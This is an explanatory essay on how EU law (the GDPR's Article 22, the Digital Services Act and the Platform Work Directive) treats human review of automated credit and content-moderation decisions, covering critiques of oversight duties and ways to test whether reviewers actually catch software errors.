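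On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. This applies if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender made a decision, the applicant could ask only the lender for an explanation, and the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. The agency, which does know, would have no duty to explain them.

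In moderation, too, one firm may score content and another act on the score. Suppose a vendor scores comments for toxicity and a small forum bans anyone whose comments score above 0.9. If the forum's only moderator confirms 99 of 100 such bans, one could argue that the vendor's score is the decision. This argument extends the SCHUFA ruling, which concerned credit and set no percentage above which reliance becomes too strong. It also applies only if the ban is serious enough to fall under Article 22.

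A high rate of agreement alone shouldn't settle the question. If 99 of the 100 bans were correct, a moderator who studied every case would also have confirmed 99.

In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. If it claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations.

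### What makes an intervention meaningful

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to turn these rulings into instructions for firms. *Meaningful Human Intervention*, its consultation draft from March 2025, drew on guidelines, court decisions, research and the AI Act's rules on oversight. The draft said that assessors need real authority to overrule the algorithm's result and must use that authority when warranted. The final version, from July 2025, requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

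Working conditions also matter. The authority warned that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome, according to Privacy-Web's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*. A reviewer who has 20 seconds to approve a ban based on a six-minute video can't watch the whole video, whatever powers the job description gives them.

Nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had a right to ask for human intervention, according to a survey the authority published in April 2026.

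### Whether Article 22 has changed

Article 22 has not been amended, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would also state that a firm may fully automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

This last change would matter most for the contract exception. At present, someone who objects to an automatic ban can argue that automation wasn't necessary, because an employee could have made the decision. The proposal would greatly weaken that argument. EDRi (2026), a European digital rights group, objects to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

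EU governments have been more cautious. An April 2026 compromise text, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition and its exceptions. But under an explanatory clause, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if software isn't the only way to make it. The two texts may therefore differ less in practice than they appear to.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament has adopted its own position, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a late-November summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

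### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies to far more moderation decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR, because the effect on the user doesn't have to be significant. When a platform removes or demotes a post or suspends an account, it must normally give the user a statement of reasons. Under Article 17 of the Act, the statement must disclose any use of automation in making the decision, and whether automation found the content. Facebook said in 2021 that giving users this information, which EU law now requires, would take considerable time and effort.

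Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform can fully automate its first decision, but Article 20(6) requires it to decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small firms are generally exempt.

The rule's wording leaves room for evasion. A firm could have a language model draft 500 replies to complaints and one supervisor approve them all at once. That would be supervision in a sense, but the human review of each complaint would be close to what the appeals court in Amsterdam called a symbolic act. A stricter reading, which would require a person to consider each complaint, fits the rule's purpose better.

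Very large platforms could afford to follow the stricter reading. The platforms and search engines that published outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints in the EU in the second half of 2025. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 1.5 million hours. If one person works 900 hours in half a year, about 1,700 people across all these companies could handle them. At ten minutes each, it would take about 8,400 people.

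A reviewer also needs information beyond the post itself. In October 2025 the European Commission said in a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. A reviewer who only sees the same post again may well catch a careless mistake, but is much less likely to learn that the post was a quotation or that a hacker had uploaded it.

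If the complaint fails, the user can go to an outside dispute body under Article 21. The platform normally pays the fee, and the user pays little or nothing. The body's decision isn't binding, so a court is still the user's strongest protection, though few people would sue over a removed post. The bodies also depend on platforms for evidence, which Meta has rarely supplied in disputes over account bans.

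### Why reported error rates are hard to compare

Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. The breakdown could show that a system works well in English but badly in Hungarian, which a single average would hide.

The figures published so far measure different things and can't be compared directly. Meta's precision figure implies that about 9% of Facebook's actions were wrong, Tumblr approved 47% of the appeals it decided, and Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases it could review.

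The Act itself does not prescribe a formula for the error rate, and the rate can vary greatly depending on the formula chosen. Suppose a system handles a million posts, of which 10,000 break a rule. It correctly removes 9,000 of them, misses the other 1,000, and also removes 1,000 posts that break no rule. Users complain about 300 removals, and the platform reverses 150.

| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
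|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals among all removals | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10% |
| Wrong removals among innocent posts | 1,000 / 990,000 | 0.1% |
| All mistakes among all posts | 2,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| Reversed removals among all removals | 150 / 10,000 | 1.5% |
| Reversals among complaints | 150 / 300 | 50% |

Each number is correct, but a firm that wants to look accurate will prefer the second. The fourth is the most misleading, because it counts every removal that nobody complained about as correct.

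Common reporting templates, which apply to data from July 2025, should make the layout more consistent, but they can't ensure that every platform judges errors equally strictly. One firm may have specialists recheck a random sample, while another counts only successful complaints as errors. The mix of content also matters, since many easy spam removals improve the average, as may be happening at Meta.

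The language figures have a related weakness. A platform with few people who read a language well has few who can notice mistakes in it, so a low error rate in that language may mean only that nobody competent checked. X, for example, reported only one moderator whose main working language was Italian.

Complaints lead to millions of reversals each half-year, so they do change outcomes, but the totals do not show how many of those reversals a person made.

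### Decisions reserved for people in platform work

The Platform Work Directive goes further than the other two laws. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers drivers, couriers and others whose paid work a digital platform organises, whether or not they are employees. Most people who post videos for advertising income are probably outside it, because the platform doesn't organise their work for a customer.

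Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. Uber's automatic suspensions, as the Dutch authority describes them, would break this rule however brief they were. The GDPR's contract exception would not exempt them.

A worker can also demand an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported. This closes the gap that Metikoš criticised, because a platform can no longer avoid explaining the algorithm by adding a person at the end. For a suspension or termination, the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day it takes effect. Workers can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

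The directive also protects the reviewers. They must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. Michigan's consultants had suggested nearly the opposite, that an examiner should need a manager's approval to overrule the software. The Digital Services Act gives content moderators no such protection, although a moderator with a quota has the same reason to agree with the software.

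At least every two years, the platform must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how its automated systems affect workers. A firm could meet this requirement with a superficial report. But the representatives will have heard from suspended workers, so they are better placed to notice a pattern than an auditor who sees only averages.

### The argument that oversight duties do harm

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, thinks laws of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that most rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence Green reviews suggests that they often can't, as do the later experiments on machine advice.

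Green's second step is more important. If the law treats oversight as a safeguard when it doesn't work, the requirement legitimises the system. An agency can buy flawed software, assign an employee to oversee it and claim that the risk is under control. Without the employee, someone might have asked whether the agency should use the software at all.

Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside the GDPR's Article 22 prohibition on solely automated decisions, even if the reviewer corrects few mistakes. If software wrongly suspends 100 of every 1,000 drivers it flags and reviewers catch five of those mistakes, 95 drivers are still wrongly suspended, but the firm has a much stronger argument that the prohibition does not apply.

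In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares human operators to the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash and protect the people inside. When a largely automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, such as the reviewer, even though that person had limited control over it, and the technology's reputation survives.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators. Another example is the Air France crash of 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the plane's speed sensors iced over, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take control.

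A moderator can be in a similar position if the screen shows a fraud score of 0.97 and a button to confirm the ban, but not the messages that produced the score. If the ban is wrong, the firm can call it human error and retrain the moderator without changing the screen. Many moderators work for outside contractors, which makes it even easier for the firm that designed the process to avoid blame.

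### Replies, and how to test a review

The Uber ruling partly counters Green's argument, because it shows that a legal duty can expose a weak review as well as excuse one. Uber pointed to its risk team, but the court refused to accept the team's existence as proof of oversight. The drivers needed an appeal to get this ruling, though, and several had support from a union and a data-rights organisation. A user who loses an account without such help is more likely to be told that "our team reviewed your case" and not to contest it.

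Green's evidence also applies less directly to moderation. The policies concern government decisions, where an official often has to predict something, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Moderators usually judge a post they can see against a written rule. In the comparison by Levi and colleagues, professional reviewers did this more precisely than any of the six models. But those reviewers worked without the models' advice, and they may be less accurate when they see a model's answer first.

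Some reasons for human review are also unrelated to average accuracy. A person can hear an explanation, ask a question and give reasons that the user can dispute. In Michigan, new information from claimants accounted for 15% of the reversals in one group of cases, which supports contacting the affected person more than reviewing the file again without them.

European law addresses Elish's concern fairly well on liability. The GDPR puts the duty on the organisation that controls the data, and the Dutch authority fined Uber, not its employees. The law does less about blame inside the company. A contractor can still dismiss a moderator for a mistake that the screen made almost inevitable, and the directive protects only those who oversee platform workers.

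The best reply to both arguments is to require organisations to test whether human review works. Under a similar proposal from Green, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight is effective, and the public would then have a say before the algorithm was used. This puts the burden on the organisation that wants the software rather than on the people it wrongly accuses.

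The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their moderation systems every year and to pay for independent audits, but it doesn't specifically require them to measure how many of the software's mistakes their reviewers catch. The AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems can stay aware of automation bias, but they may still fail to resist it.

The share of decisions that reviewers overturn is a tempting measure and a poor one. Suppose reviewers at two firms each overturn nine of every 1,000 bans, all of them correctly:

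| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Bans proposed by software | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong bans among them | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong bans that reviewers clear | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong bans that remain | 1 | 91 |

Firm A's reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes and firm B's catch 9%, but the firms have the same overturn rate, so a regulator who saw only that rate could not tell them apart.

Planted cases can test whether reviewers catch mistakes. If each firm secretly adds 100 wrongful bans to its queue, firm A's reviewers should overturn about 90 and firm B's about nine. Even a reviewer who overturns 80% of wrongful bans on average would usually score between 72 and 88, which is precise enough to tell real review from a formality. The firm also has to plant some correct bans, since a reviewer who overturned every ban would otherwise get a perfect score. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the test cases,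 and staff should stop any planted ban from reaching a real user.

If reviewers do badly, the firm can change their workload or what their screens show, then test again. If nothing helps, Green says the organisation should stop using the algorithm for that decision. That rule is reasonable for decisions that end someone's livelihood. For copied spam, where a wrongful removal does little harm, a platform could instead disclose that the first decision is automated and have its reviewers handle complaints.
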